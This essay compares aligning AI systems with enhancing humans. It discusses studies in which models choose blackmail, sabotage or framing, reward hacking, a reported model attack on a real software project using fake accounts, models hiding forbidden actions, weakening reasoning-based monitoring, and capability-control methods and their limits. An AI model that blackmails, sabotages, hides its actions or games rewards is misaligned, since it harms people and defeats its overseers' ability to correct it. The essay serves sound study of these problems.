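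expected value of an action = Σ P(U | evidence) × (how well the action does according to U)

Each U is one hypothesis about what people value, and P(U | evidence) is the probability the AI gives it after looking at the evidence. The Σ means a sum over all the hypotheses.

Such an AI would often have a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it is 90% sure that people want a drastic plan, which is worth 10 points if they do and −100 if they don't. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. If asking loses the AI one point and always gets a truthful answer, asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. Asking remains the better choice until the AI is more than 99% sure. The AI also doesn't need to defend a mistaken view of human values, because a correction helps it reach its goal.

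It is hard to choose which hypotheses the AI should consider and what should count as evidence. *Superintelligence 21*, the reading group's guide to value learning, lists both as open questions. If the AI starts by giving the right answer a probability of zero, no evidence can change that. If it treats whatever people say as proof of what they value, it could persuade them to say something convenient. Chalmers similarly warns of an AI that fulfills our values by changing them. People's behavior is also hard to interpret. One reader of *Superintelligence 14* wanted a cookie but turned it down to lose weight, and would have eaten it at once if told they had three months to live. A value learner would have to work out how these sincere choices fit together.

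### What language models change

All the techniques Bostrom considered faced a timing problem. An early AI would be too simple to understand an idea like human welfare, and by the time it could understand it, the AI might be too powerful to correct.

Language models learn in a more convenient order, acquiring the relevant concepts while they are still weak enough for people to correct them. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. To predict how a story about a broken promise continues, the network has to learn something about promises, resentment and forgiveness. The developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant only afterwards. In 2014, a reader of *Superintelligence 14* wondered whether a program could read Bostrom's book, understand what friendliness means, and then be friendly. Current models can read the book and understand most of what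 friendliness means.

The later training combines two of the techniques on Bostrom's list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the preference model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, which is a crude form of value learning. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Any errors in the preference model carry over to the language model. Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's preference model was poor at choosing good examples of how an AI should behave when working on its own, probably because it was bad at evaluating such situations.

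Language models also have no separate place where their goals are stored. Chalmers noted that discussions of AI values tend to assume that an AI's goals are independent of its reasoning, and that real AIs might not be designed that way. In a language model, the same network produces both its knowledge and its behavior. This arrangement avoids the danger of one badly written utility function, but it means nobody can look up the model's goals.

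Learning from human text doesn't guarantee good values. A network that can predict what a kind doctor would write can also predict what a blackmailer would write, and many of the AIs in its training text are science fiction villains. Training has to make the model reliably play one character out of all those it could play.

### Training that carries over to new situations

The blackmail test is one of three that Kutasov and colleagues used to study how well such training works. In the other two, a model could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose the harmful action in 22% of trials on average. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The researchers concluded that when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave. It also misbehaved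 more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then gave copies of the model different extra training, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
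| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior had little effect unless they included good reasons for it. The advice conversations gave the most encouraging result because they looked nothing like the test, since a human faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. As the last step in preparing this material, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

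In another experiment, a model was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of these texts were designed around the test. In a similar experiment on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In related work, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios. They reported improvements on several other tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits what its developers intend. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on one of OpenAI's openly available models. That model also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training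 data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

### Training that does not

Kutasov and colleagues also found that good test results can be misleading. Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered its rate of harmful choices there but did not improve its behavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

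Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's progress. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside AI models, reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned AI systems attacking real people and computer systems, and trying to hide forbidden actions.

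One of these incidents shows that an AI can have moral knowledge without acting on it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Investigators later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when researchers asked about it separately.

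The good and bad results may be compatible, because they come from different kinds of situations. The blackmail scenarios present an obvious moral choice, and a model that has practiced ethical reasoning can recognize it. A shortcut in a programming task may look like an ordinary way to finish the job, especially if training has rewarded similar shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking when the shortcut earns a high score but defeats the purpose of the task. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking where training encourages it. They recommend finding ways to make the rewards fit the constitution, which is harder than writing good stories.

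It is also getting harder to find out what a model's values are. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Asking a model directly also has limits. After training on the constitution, the models Kutasov and colleagues studied gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe.

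### How alien is the starting point?

Chalmers divides future AI into two kinds. Human-based AI, made by extending or emulating human beings, would probably share our basic values. Those values have faults, but we at least understand them. Non-human-based AI is everything else, and its makers have to supply its values. Chalmers therefore recommends developing human-based AI first if possible, but doubts that anyone could hold back the other kind.

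Language models are non-human-based by this definition, since none of them extends or copies a particular person. But they are less foreign than the machines Bostrom imagined, because they learn from a vast record of human thought. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. Hubinger would find it a close call to choose between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average human, and would probably pick Claude, but is very worried about future models.

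The evidence no longer supports the claim that an AI built from scratch must start with alien motives. Bostrom's more important point, that its makers can't count on it having the values they intended, still holds. Initial motives could also become more alien again. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, expects powerful future AIs to be reinforcement learners, more like MuZero, a program that taught itself board games and video games, than like language models. Human writing would have less influence on an AI that learned mostly from its own trial and error, and Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a system care about people.

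Even good values might not last as AIs design their successors. Chalmers gives the example of an AI that has to build a powerful successor quickly in an emergency and has no time to get the successor's values right. He suggested giving the first AIs a strong aversion to creating new ones, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. AI companies instead use their current models for much of the work of building new ones.

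## Judging whether enhanced people would keep humane values

Enhancing people seems to avoid the problem of getting values into an AI, because most people already care about others. Whether they would still care after being enhanced depends on how far the enhancement goes. Even if they did, everyone else's safety would depend on how many enhanced people there are and how much power they hold.

People who argue about this often have different plans in mind:

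- A research team of perhaps a few dozen people, slightly beyond today's best scientists, who work on one hard problem such as AI safety.
- An enhanced population of millions, born over several decades, who end up doing most of a society's science and running many of its institutions.
- An unlimited mind, meaning one person (most likely an emulation) whose intelligence keeps rising until it far exceeds everyone else's.

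Only the unlimited mind would clearly be a superintelligence, although a large enough population might be a collective one. All the evidence about intelligence and character comes from people within the normal human range, so it applies most directly to the research team and hardly at all to the unlimited mind.

### A research team

*Why would making humans smarter help?* makes the case for trusting a small team. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent opponents of the race to build superintelligence. They think AI alignment is solvable but too hard for today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right. Alchemists had the same trouble, sincerely believing they were close to making gold. They argue that handing the problem to an AI wouldn't help, because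 an AI clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

Smarter humans might do better, and they come "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else, whereas an AI that sounds human may work very differently inside. The enhancement could also stay small, so nobody would have to stay sane while their mind grew millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares want people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, smart enough to notice when they are rationalizing and to stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work.

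Yudkowsky and Soares require that the candidates start out visibly altruistic, that their intelligence rise slowly, and that they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even then, people could reasonably fear a power grab. They also expect the team to need years or decades, so their plan starts with a halt to AI development.

The available methods make the first two conditions hard to meet. Enhancing known altruists slowly would require a technique that works on adults. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing the genes in an adult's brain could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, and expects success to come from changing eggs, sperm or embryos instead. But an embryo has no record of altruism, and it receives its whole enhancement at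 once. The institution would have to wait for the children to grow up and then recruit those with good characters, and by then the candidates would be cleverer than their interviewers.

Screening would matter a lot, even for a small team. Studies using the standard clinical interview find psychopathy in roughly 1% of adults. If enhancement didn't change that rate, a team of 50 chosen without regard to character would have about a 40% chance of including at least one psychopath. Screening that caught nine out of ten psychopaths would cut the chance to about 5%. However, a brilliant psychopath who wanted the job would probably be unusually good at passing the screening.

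Even "modest" enhancement would also be a large change. Benson-Tilsen aims for seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of about 205, and advises against going higher because each further change to the process that makes a human being adds risk. Probably nobody alive has an IQ that high, so the team's members would be outside the range of people psychologists have studied.

Camille Williams, Hugo Peyre and colleagues (2023) compared UK Biobank volunteers who scored at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence with those who scored near the average. The high scorers were no more likely to have mental disorders, and were less likely to have had general anxiety or post-traumatic stress. This counts against the idea that intelligence itself makes people unstable, at least up to an IQ of about 130 or 140.

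Experiments on power show why the institution matters as well as the people. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had volunteers act as leaders who set the payouts for themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found more encouraging evidence that selecting the right people can help. In their research, power went with greater selfishness only in people who didn't see being moral as an important part of their identity.

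So careful recruitment probably helps, but an institution shouldn't rely on it alone. The volunteers in these experiments played for small sums in short sessions, which is very different from spending decades as one of the few people who can decide what happens to AI.

A team could also mean well and still choose badly. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026), a list of ways in which amplifying human intelligence might make an AI catastrophe more likely, Benson-Tilsen considers the danger of making people more capable but not wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would do little harm with an adult's self-control, but could do a lot without it. (Benson-Tilsen supports enhancement and doesn't fully believe many of the arguments on the list.)

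A commenter there offered informal evidence that good judgment about large dangers may have little to do with intelligence. Several million people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks from AI. This assumes that anyone with good judgment would agree about the danger and change careers because of it, which many thoughtful people would dispute. But it is a fair reason not to expect wisdom to rise automatically with IQ.

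### Are humane values inherited or learned?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) disputes the idea that people are "pre-aligned", arguing that nobody would call an AI aligned if it behaved as humans do. Humans have innate drives for survival, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the general good. Clever people sometimes plan elaborate betrayals, and wealth and power tend to corrupt even those who started out well.

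Millidge also argues that the values we most want a superintelligence to have, such as fairness and concern for strangers, are mainly cultural. They often conflict with our innate drives. Societies developed them because cooperation needs them, and pass them on through language. A language model can therefore learn them too, as today's models largely have. On this view, enhancing people has an advantage over aligning AI only if humans have some special access to good values, and Millidge thinks they don't.

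But people can know these values without caring about them. Psychopaths grow up with the same stories and rules as everyone else and can usually say which actions are wrong, but this has little effect on what they want. Most people also have empathy, guilt and affection, which help moral teaching shape what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to inherit these emotions, whereas an AI's training has to supply some substitute. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project suggests that developers don't yet have a reliable substitute.

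Millidge is therefore probably right that nobody inherits a complete set of humane values, but a normal human brain still looks like a better place to start. That advantage is fragile, though, because a psychopath's brain has much the same architecture as anyone else's.

#### Values that change over time

A person could also start with good values and lose them. Value drift is a gradual change in what a person or society cares about, and Millidge thinks history has plenty of examples. Our values differ greatly from those of almost every past society, many of which would have seen ours as a moral decline. We judge this change to be progress by the values it produced, and we have no other history to compare it with. Enhanced people might adopt values that we would find just as objectionable, and be as sure as we are that they had improved.

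Keeping today's values isn't obviously safe either. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. The same worry applies to giving people with ordinary preferences far more ability to satisfy them. A slaveholding society that enhanced its members would have become better at running a slave economy, unless the enhancement also made them question slavery.

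*The case for radically enhancing humanity* quotes the bioethicist John Harris, who considers education and cognitive enhancement the most promising ways to improve people morally. Harris argues that racism and similar prejudices, unlike a fear of snakes, depend partly on bad reasoning, so better reasoning could weaken them. The article also gives the counterexamples of a misguided ethicist and an ecoterrorist, who can be dangerous without being stupid or misinformed. Intelligence probably helps most when someone's cruelty rests on a factual mistake, and much less when they know the facts and don't care.

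The kind of value drift seen in history takes generations, so it is a minor concern for a team that works for 20 years. It matters much more for a population whose children and grandchildren will inherit most of the power in their society.

### A large enhanced population

Millidge imagines a program that spends a trillion dollars a year, about as much as companies spend on data centers. At $100,000 per child, it would produce 10 million enhanced people a year, roughly China's annual births. Society would soon depend on them for new ideas and economic growth, and therefore on their decisions.

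Nobody could choose all the parents or check every child's character. If 10 million enhanced children were born each year, a psychopathy rate of 1% would mean 100,000 new psychopaths a year with extraordinary abilities. Developers who succeed in aligning one AI can copy it exactly, but enhanced people would differ in their genes and upbringing, and even clones would differ somewhat.

However, ordinary societies also contain dangerous people and survive because the majority keeps them in check. Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement would strengthen this majority too if everyone could get it. If only a small group could, its members might escape everyone else's control, and some might take advantage of that. Enhancing a large population may therefore be safer than enhancing a small elite, even though the larger group would contain more dangerous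 people. This protection works only while no single person can do irreversible harm before others can respond.

Benson-Tilsen also applies the "reversal test" by considering whether the opposite change would be an improvement. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would protect it from AI. It would be a coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it would probably help.

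The weakness of this argument is that today's level of ability may be special. Schools, courts and families have all adapted to roughly that level, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in the later article. Adults might struggle to teach values to children who can see through every bad argument, or to notice when those children are lying. The first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually overconfident or willing to break rules, and might raise their children to be the same. If other people persecuted the children, some would grow up with little reason to care about society. If the first enhanced people formed a close community, they might share mistakes and stop correcting one another.

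#### Genes for kindness

IQ and agreeableness have a genetic correlation of –0.10, so selecting for IQ alone would make people slightly less agreeable. About 40% of the variation in agreeableness is genetic. If the correlation held, a 30-point rise in IQ would lower average agreeableness by about 0.2 of a standard deviation, and a 100-point rise would lower it by about 0.6.

A small change in the average has a larger effect at the extremes. After a 30-point rise, about 1.6% of people would be as disagreeable as the least agreeable 1% are today, and after a 100-point rise, about 4% would be. This would hardly affect a carefully chosen team, but in a population of millions it could mean tens or hundreds of thousands more people who are hard to live with. Researchers estimated the correlation from ordinary people, and nobody knows whether it would hold after a 100-point rise.

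Parents or clinics could try to offset the change by selecting for personality as well, but polygenic scores predict personality much less well than IQ. If a score explained 1% of the variance in agreeableness, choosing the most agreeable of ten embryos would raise the trait by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Several rounds of selection would raise it further. However, Millidge notes that researchers have few people at the extremes of any trait to learn from, and that each attempt would take about 20 years to assess.

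Animal breeding suggests that selection can change temperament substantially when breeders can measure the trait they want. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of pups eagerly sought human contact by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Their institute also bred a line of aggressive foxes by selecting in the opposite direction.

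Tameness in a fox is just friendliness to people, but it is much harder to say what to measure when selecting for good human beings. Personality questionnaires measure agreeableness through traits such as trust, politeness and sympathy. A very agreeable person might treat everyone kindly, or might go along with a cruel leader to avoid an argument, and a government might prefer people who do the latter.

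#### Intelligence and cooperation

The best experimental evidence for optimism is *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019), a study of students at the University of Warwick. The researchers gave the students a reasoning test and divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Two days later, the students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 45 minutes against anonymous partners from their own group.

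In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so they could expect three more rounds. Defecting against a cooperative partner therefore gained a player 2 points immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the player would earn an average of 69 fewer points (3 × 23) in later rounds.

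Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the higher-scoring students cooperated 80–90% of the time and the lower-scoring students about 40%. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to mistakes. The lower-scoring students more often defected just after both players had cooperated, giving up a profitable arrangement for two extra points. The higher-scoring students punished defection at least as firmly as the others.

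The higher scorers weren't kinder. Afterwards, both groups were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, which gave students less to lose by defecting, cooperation was low in both groups except in one session. More agreeable students cooperated more at first, but this difference faded with experience.

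These results suggest that enhanced people might be good at keeping agreements with one another, but they give less reassurance about how enhanced people would treat everyone else. A follow-up paper, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022), found that mixed groups cooperated more overall than separated ones. Lower-scoring players did better in mixed groups, but higher-scoring players did worse than they did among themselves. Enhanced people might therefore have a selfish reason to deal mainly with one another.

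Knowing who is smarter makes cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023), some players received information about their own and their partner's test scores. Higher scorers then trusted lower-scoring partners less and cooperated less with them, so lower scorers more often cooperated alone and got the worst payoff. In a second game, players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favoring a different player. Higher scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred, although this changed when the payoffs were more unequal.

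Enhanced people and those they dealt with would usually know who was enhanced, so this experiment is probably a better guide than the anonymous ones. But the gap between enhanced and ordinary people would be much larger than that between two students at the same university. Distrust might grow with the gap, or people might learn to manage it over years of working together, which a laboratory session can't show.

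### One mind enhanced without limit

The strongest warnings about sanity concern minds enhanced far beyond the human range. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that the brain evolved to work within narrow limits and is not adapted to major upgrades. Even a change in the balance of its chemical signals can trigger schizophrenia. The further an enhancement departs from the brain's natural design, the greater the risk of insanity, and an insane person of superhuman intelligence could endanger everyone. Yudkowsky suggested that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

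The 2008 chapter is consistent with the case Yudkowsky made with Soares in 2025, since the two differ mainly in how much enhancement they consider. The chapter mostly discussed a scanned brain that people upgrade until it is "super-smart", while the 2025 supplement proposes stopping soon after Einstein's level. Yudkowsky also accepted in 2008 that a kind human being starts with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply.

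Williams syndrome shows how a change in the brain can affect someone's feelings toward others. People with the condition are missing about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. They usually find spatial tasks very difficult but talk fluently, and many of the children treat strangers as friends. Researchers still disagree about why. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the frontal parts of the brain have too much influence because other parts are unusually small. If he is right, enlarging one brain region to improve reasoning might also change how trusting or fearful a person is.

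*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) argues that attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire when people don't understand them well. But brains can adapt to large changes, especially early in life. Some children who lose half their brain to surgery for severe epilepsy grow up able to walk and hold a conversation. A genetically enhanced brain would benefit from this adaptability because it would develop with its new genes from the beginning. Most of those genes would also already be common in healthy people. The warning about sanity therefore applies much less to a genetic gain of 30 IQ points than to rebuilding an adult mind while it is running.

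Benson-Tilsen expects value drift to be worst in emulations. Most other methods start with a working human brain and change part of it, whereas an emulation's makers have to reconstruct everything. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people want, but they are more varied than the cortex and would take more scientific work to copy. A team in a hurry might get the reasoning right first and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to work. The result would be a distorted emulation of the kind Bostrom described.

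Even a perfect copy's values might change as it was upgraded. An emulation that checked its values after every upgrade would be checking them with its upgraded mind, so it might approve of a change that its earlier self would have hated. Small risks would also add up. If each upgrade had a 1% chance of causing a serious change that nobody noticed, the chance of getting through a hundred upgrades without one would be only 37%. Taking smaller steps would help only if it reduced the risk of each step by a larger factor than it increased the number of steps.

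The reasons for cooperation would also weaken. In the Warwick game, defecting was unwise because the partner could retaliate in later rounds. A mind that no longer needed anyone's help and had no reason to fear punishment would gain its two points by defecting and lose nothing. People with great power often treat others well anyway, because they care about them or want their respect. Whether an unlimited mind treated others well would depend almost entirely on those motives, which repeated upgrades might change.

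A research team could gradually turn into this case. Its members might decide that their problem needed slightly more intelligence than they had, or that a rival group was about to overtake them. Each further enhancement could look reasonable to the people choosing it, so someone outside the team would need the power to refuse it.

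## Choosing limits and safeguards for each route

Refusing someone a further enhancement is a form of capability control, because it limits what they can do. Bostrom meant his four methods of capability control mainly for machines, whose operators own the hardware and can change almost anything on it, and using most of these methods on a person would be a crime.

Bostrom treats control as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent) who has different interests and knows more about the work, as shareholders rely on managers. An AI project has two such problems, because its sponsors have to control the engineers and the engineers have to control the AI. Background checks and outside auditors work fairly well on engineers, but Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI would need new techniques. An enhanced person is a human agent,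 so the old techniques still apply, though they may work less well. *Why would making humans smarter help?* accepts that these problems matter much more for a group whose task is to create superintelligence.

### Four ways to limit a machine

Boxing restricts the channels through which an AI can affect the world. Physical containment keeps it in a sealed facility without robotic arms or radio links, and informational containment limits what it can communicate, at the extreme to yes or no answers. Bostrom liked physical containment because it is easy to add to almost any design and unlikely to make things worse. But a completely isolated AI is useless, and an AI can influence the people who read its answers.

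A boxed AI can still do valuable work if its answers are easy to check. Finding a mathematical proof may take genius, but a simple program can verify one. If checking each answer takes a lot of work, people could check a random sample. Neither method works for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a new constitution would work well in a century.

Incentives can give an AI reasons to cooperate even if it doesn't share its operators' goals. In Bostrom's most detailed version, which Danaher explains for IEET, the AI's final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers that its operators release one at a time and can destroy. Suppose the next string is worth 99% of everything the AI could ever gain, and all later strings together are worth 1%. If the AI has a 1% risk of losing each string when it cooperates, cooperating is worth about 0.99 of the maximum. If misbehaving raises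 the risk for the next string to 2%, it is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.98. The AI therefore cooperates, and has little reason to make long-term plans.

That thin margin disappears if the AI thinks its operators are more than about 2% likely to break their promise or lose their jobs. The operators also have to recognize good behavior and get the AI to want the strings, which is a value-loading problem.

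Stunting means giving an AI slow hardware, little memory or limited data. If these limits are too weak, the AI may still be dangerous, but if they are too strict, it is just ordinary software. It is also hard to confine an AI to one subject by limiting its data because, as Bostrom pointed out, it can learn from facts about chemistry something about the instruments and society that produced them.

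A tripwire shuts a system down when it detects a warning sign in the system's behavior (such as an attempt to use a forbidden connection), ability (such as unexpectedly fast improvement) or internal content (such as a change in how the system represents its goals). It achieves nothing if impatient managers restart the system after a token change. Monitoring content requires understanding what happens inside the system, and Bostrom thought this requirement might be a reason to avoid some neural networks.

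Bostrom considered all four methods useful during development but doubted that they could control a mature superintelligence, because it might find weaknesses that people had missed. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's guide to these methods, adds that even if a project successfully restrains its AI, it only delays the problem, because a less careful project can build an unrestrained one.

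Some reviewers of Bostrom's book were less worried. Brian Clegg thought Bostrom paid too little attention to simple ways of cutting the power. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to keep correcting AIs as they do other machines, and noted that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That is no longer true since Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, although developers can still retrain or switch off today's models. An off switch also protects the public only if the people in charge of it want to use it, and a political scientist in the reading group objected that people who say "we" will control AI are forgetting about rival countries and competing agencies.

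### Which limits suit which minds

| Method | Pure AI | Emulations | Enhanced people | Hybrid systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Possible, but makes the AI less useful | Possible, but may be imprisonment | Imprisonment, unless they agree to limited restrictions | Can confine the AI but not its human partner |
| Incentives | Unreliable while nobody knows what the AI wants | Promising, but copying weakens punishment | The best method, while others can enforce the law | Work on the person, less surely on the AI |
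| Stunting | Easy | Slowing is easy, but altering the mind is like forced drugging | Wrong once a person exists, but planners can set a ceiling beforehand | Can limit the AI's tools and access |
| Tripwires | Tests, activity logs and internal monitoring | The same, at a cost to privacy | Audits and financial disclosure | Logs of what the person and the AI exchange |

Pure AI allows the widest choice of control methods. Incentives are the weakest of them, because it is hard to reward a system without knowing what it values.

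An emulation runs on a computer, so every control method is technically possible, but those who use them may be mistreating a person. Incentives should work better on an emulation than on a pure AI, since an emulation probably wants company, respect and safety, as people do. But a fine or a prison sentence might not deter an emulation that has a thousand copies elsewhere.

Enhanced people could agree to some confinement. Los Alamos scientists accepted censored mail and restricted travel during the Second World War, but these restrictions did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Stunting an adult's intelligence would be easy but indefensible. One participant in the *Superintelligence 13* discussion observed that sedatives reliably slow the whole mind, whereas stimulants improve some abilities and disturb others. A limit on how far clinics may enhance embryos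 is much easier to justify, because it takes nothing away from anyone alive.

Incentives suit people best because societies already depend on them. *Superintelligence 13* cites Robin Hanson's argument that we trust our neighbors because we share institutions that keep the peace, not because we are sure they share our values. Hanson thought the same institutions could keep AIs in check. But as Bostrom notes, law can't restrain anyone more powerful than everyone else combined, a limit that applies to an enhanced person as much as to an AI.

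In a hybrid system, an operator can confine the AI, but the person who reads its advice still leaves work knowing what it said. The system's logs may record what the AI suggested but not why the person agreed.

### What operators can see and change

Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI, largely because developers have far more access to an AI than anyone has to a person. He compares them in six ways:

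- Developers know an AI's learning algorithm, its rewards and what it trained on. Nobody understands the brain that well, and genetic engineers would control only the genome.
- Developers can read a model's written reasoning and probe its internal activity without the model noticing. People notice when they are in a brain scanner, and scans reveal little about complicated plans.
- Developers choose an AI's training data and can test it in simulated worlds. Children find their own sources of information, and may decide to do the opposite of what their teachers tell them.
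- Developers can pause an AI, return it to an earlier version, or start several copies from the same point and train them differently. Nobody can do any of this with a living brain.
- Developers can edit a network or retrain it to remove bad behavior. Similar changes to a brain would be crude and could damage other abilities.
- Developers can copy an aligned AI exactly, whereas educators would have to succeed with every enhanced person.

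This access helps only if someone notices a problem in time. Returning an AI to an earlier version doesn't undo an attack it has already carried out. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less useful. And when an AI is copied exactly, any flaw the developers missed will be in every copy.

Many of these measures would be wrong to use on people, even if they were possible. Millidge asks what a society would do if a tenth of its enhanced children turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Killing them, imprisoning them for life or forcibly altering their minds would be dreadful, and most of them might not yet have committed a crime.

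Millidge concludes that if we can't align AI with all these tools, we have no hope of aligning enhanced people. This follows only if people need as much control as AI does, and there are reasons to think they need less:

- People are slow. Fifty researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year put in 100,000 hours between them. Ten thousand copies of an AI running nonstop at human speed would do the same in ten hours.
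- Enhanced people would at first be few. They would need other people's help to do anything large, and any of those people could refuse or warn others.
- People die. A tyrant's rule ends eventually, though brilliant scientists might find ways to extend it.
- People are hard to copy. One dangerous person can't become a million in an afternoon.
- Courts, police and tax offices already have authority over people and long experience of dealing with them.

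Millidge partly accepts the argument about speed, because the first enhanced children would give society 10 to 20 years' warning. These reasons are strongest for a small research team and weaker for a program that produces 10 million enhanced people a year. Most of the reasons fail for emulations, which could be fast, numerous and immortal.

### What the containment proof shows

Alfonseca and colleagues argue in their 2016 preprint that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence will stay contained, even with a perfect set of rules. Their proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of what was predicted.

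The proof about harm has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any program and any input. Write a new program that runs the first one in isolation and does something harmful if it stops.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original stops, so the checker's answer reveals whether the original stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every program. That is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

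Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no procedure can block all of its harmful actions while allowing all of its harmless ones.

This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a proof that one particular program is safe. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, gives a simple tic-tac-toe program as an example of software that people can verify and control completely. The preprint compares containment to identifying "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2016 there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024, although no general method can settle every machine of every size.

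*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) extends the proof and shows what a checker can still do. Watching a program will eventually catch any forbidden action it takes, but can't establish that it will never take one. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

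Such cases seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random short programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. But a superintelligence trying to deceive a checker wouldn't write its programs at random.

A more cautious checker would approve only programs it could prove safe and reject everything else, including many harmless programs. Linux already does this for small programs that extend its core. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal proofs are useful for restricted tasks such as scheduling trains, but think they are unusable for a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty. This practical objection is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their theorem. Harm to people is also much harder to define than Pérez-Acle's "forbidden operation", which is a single, exactly defined event.

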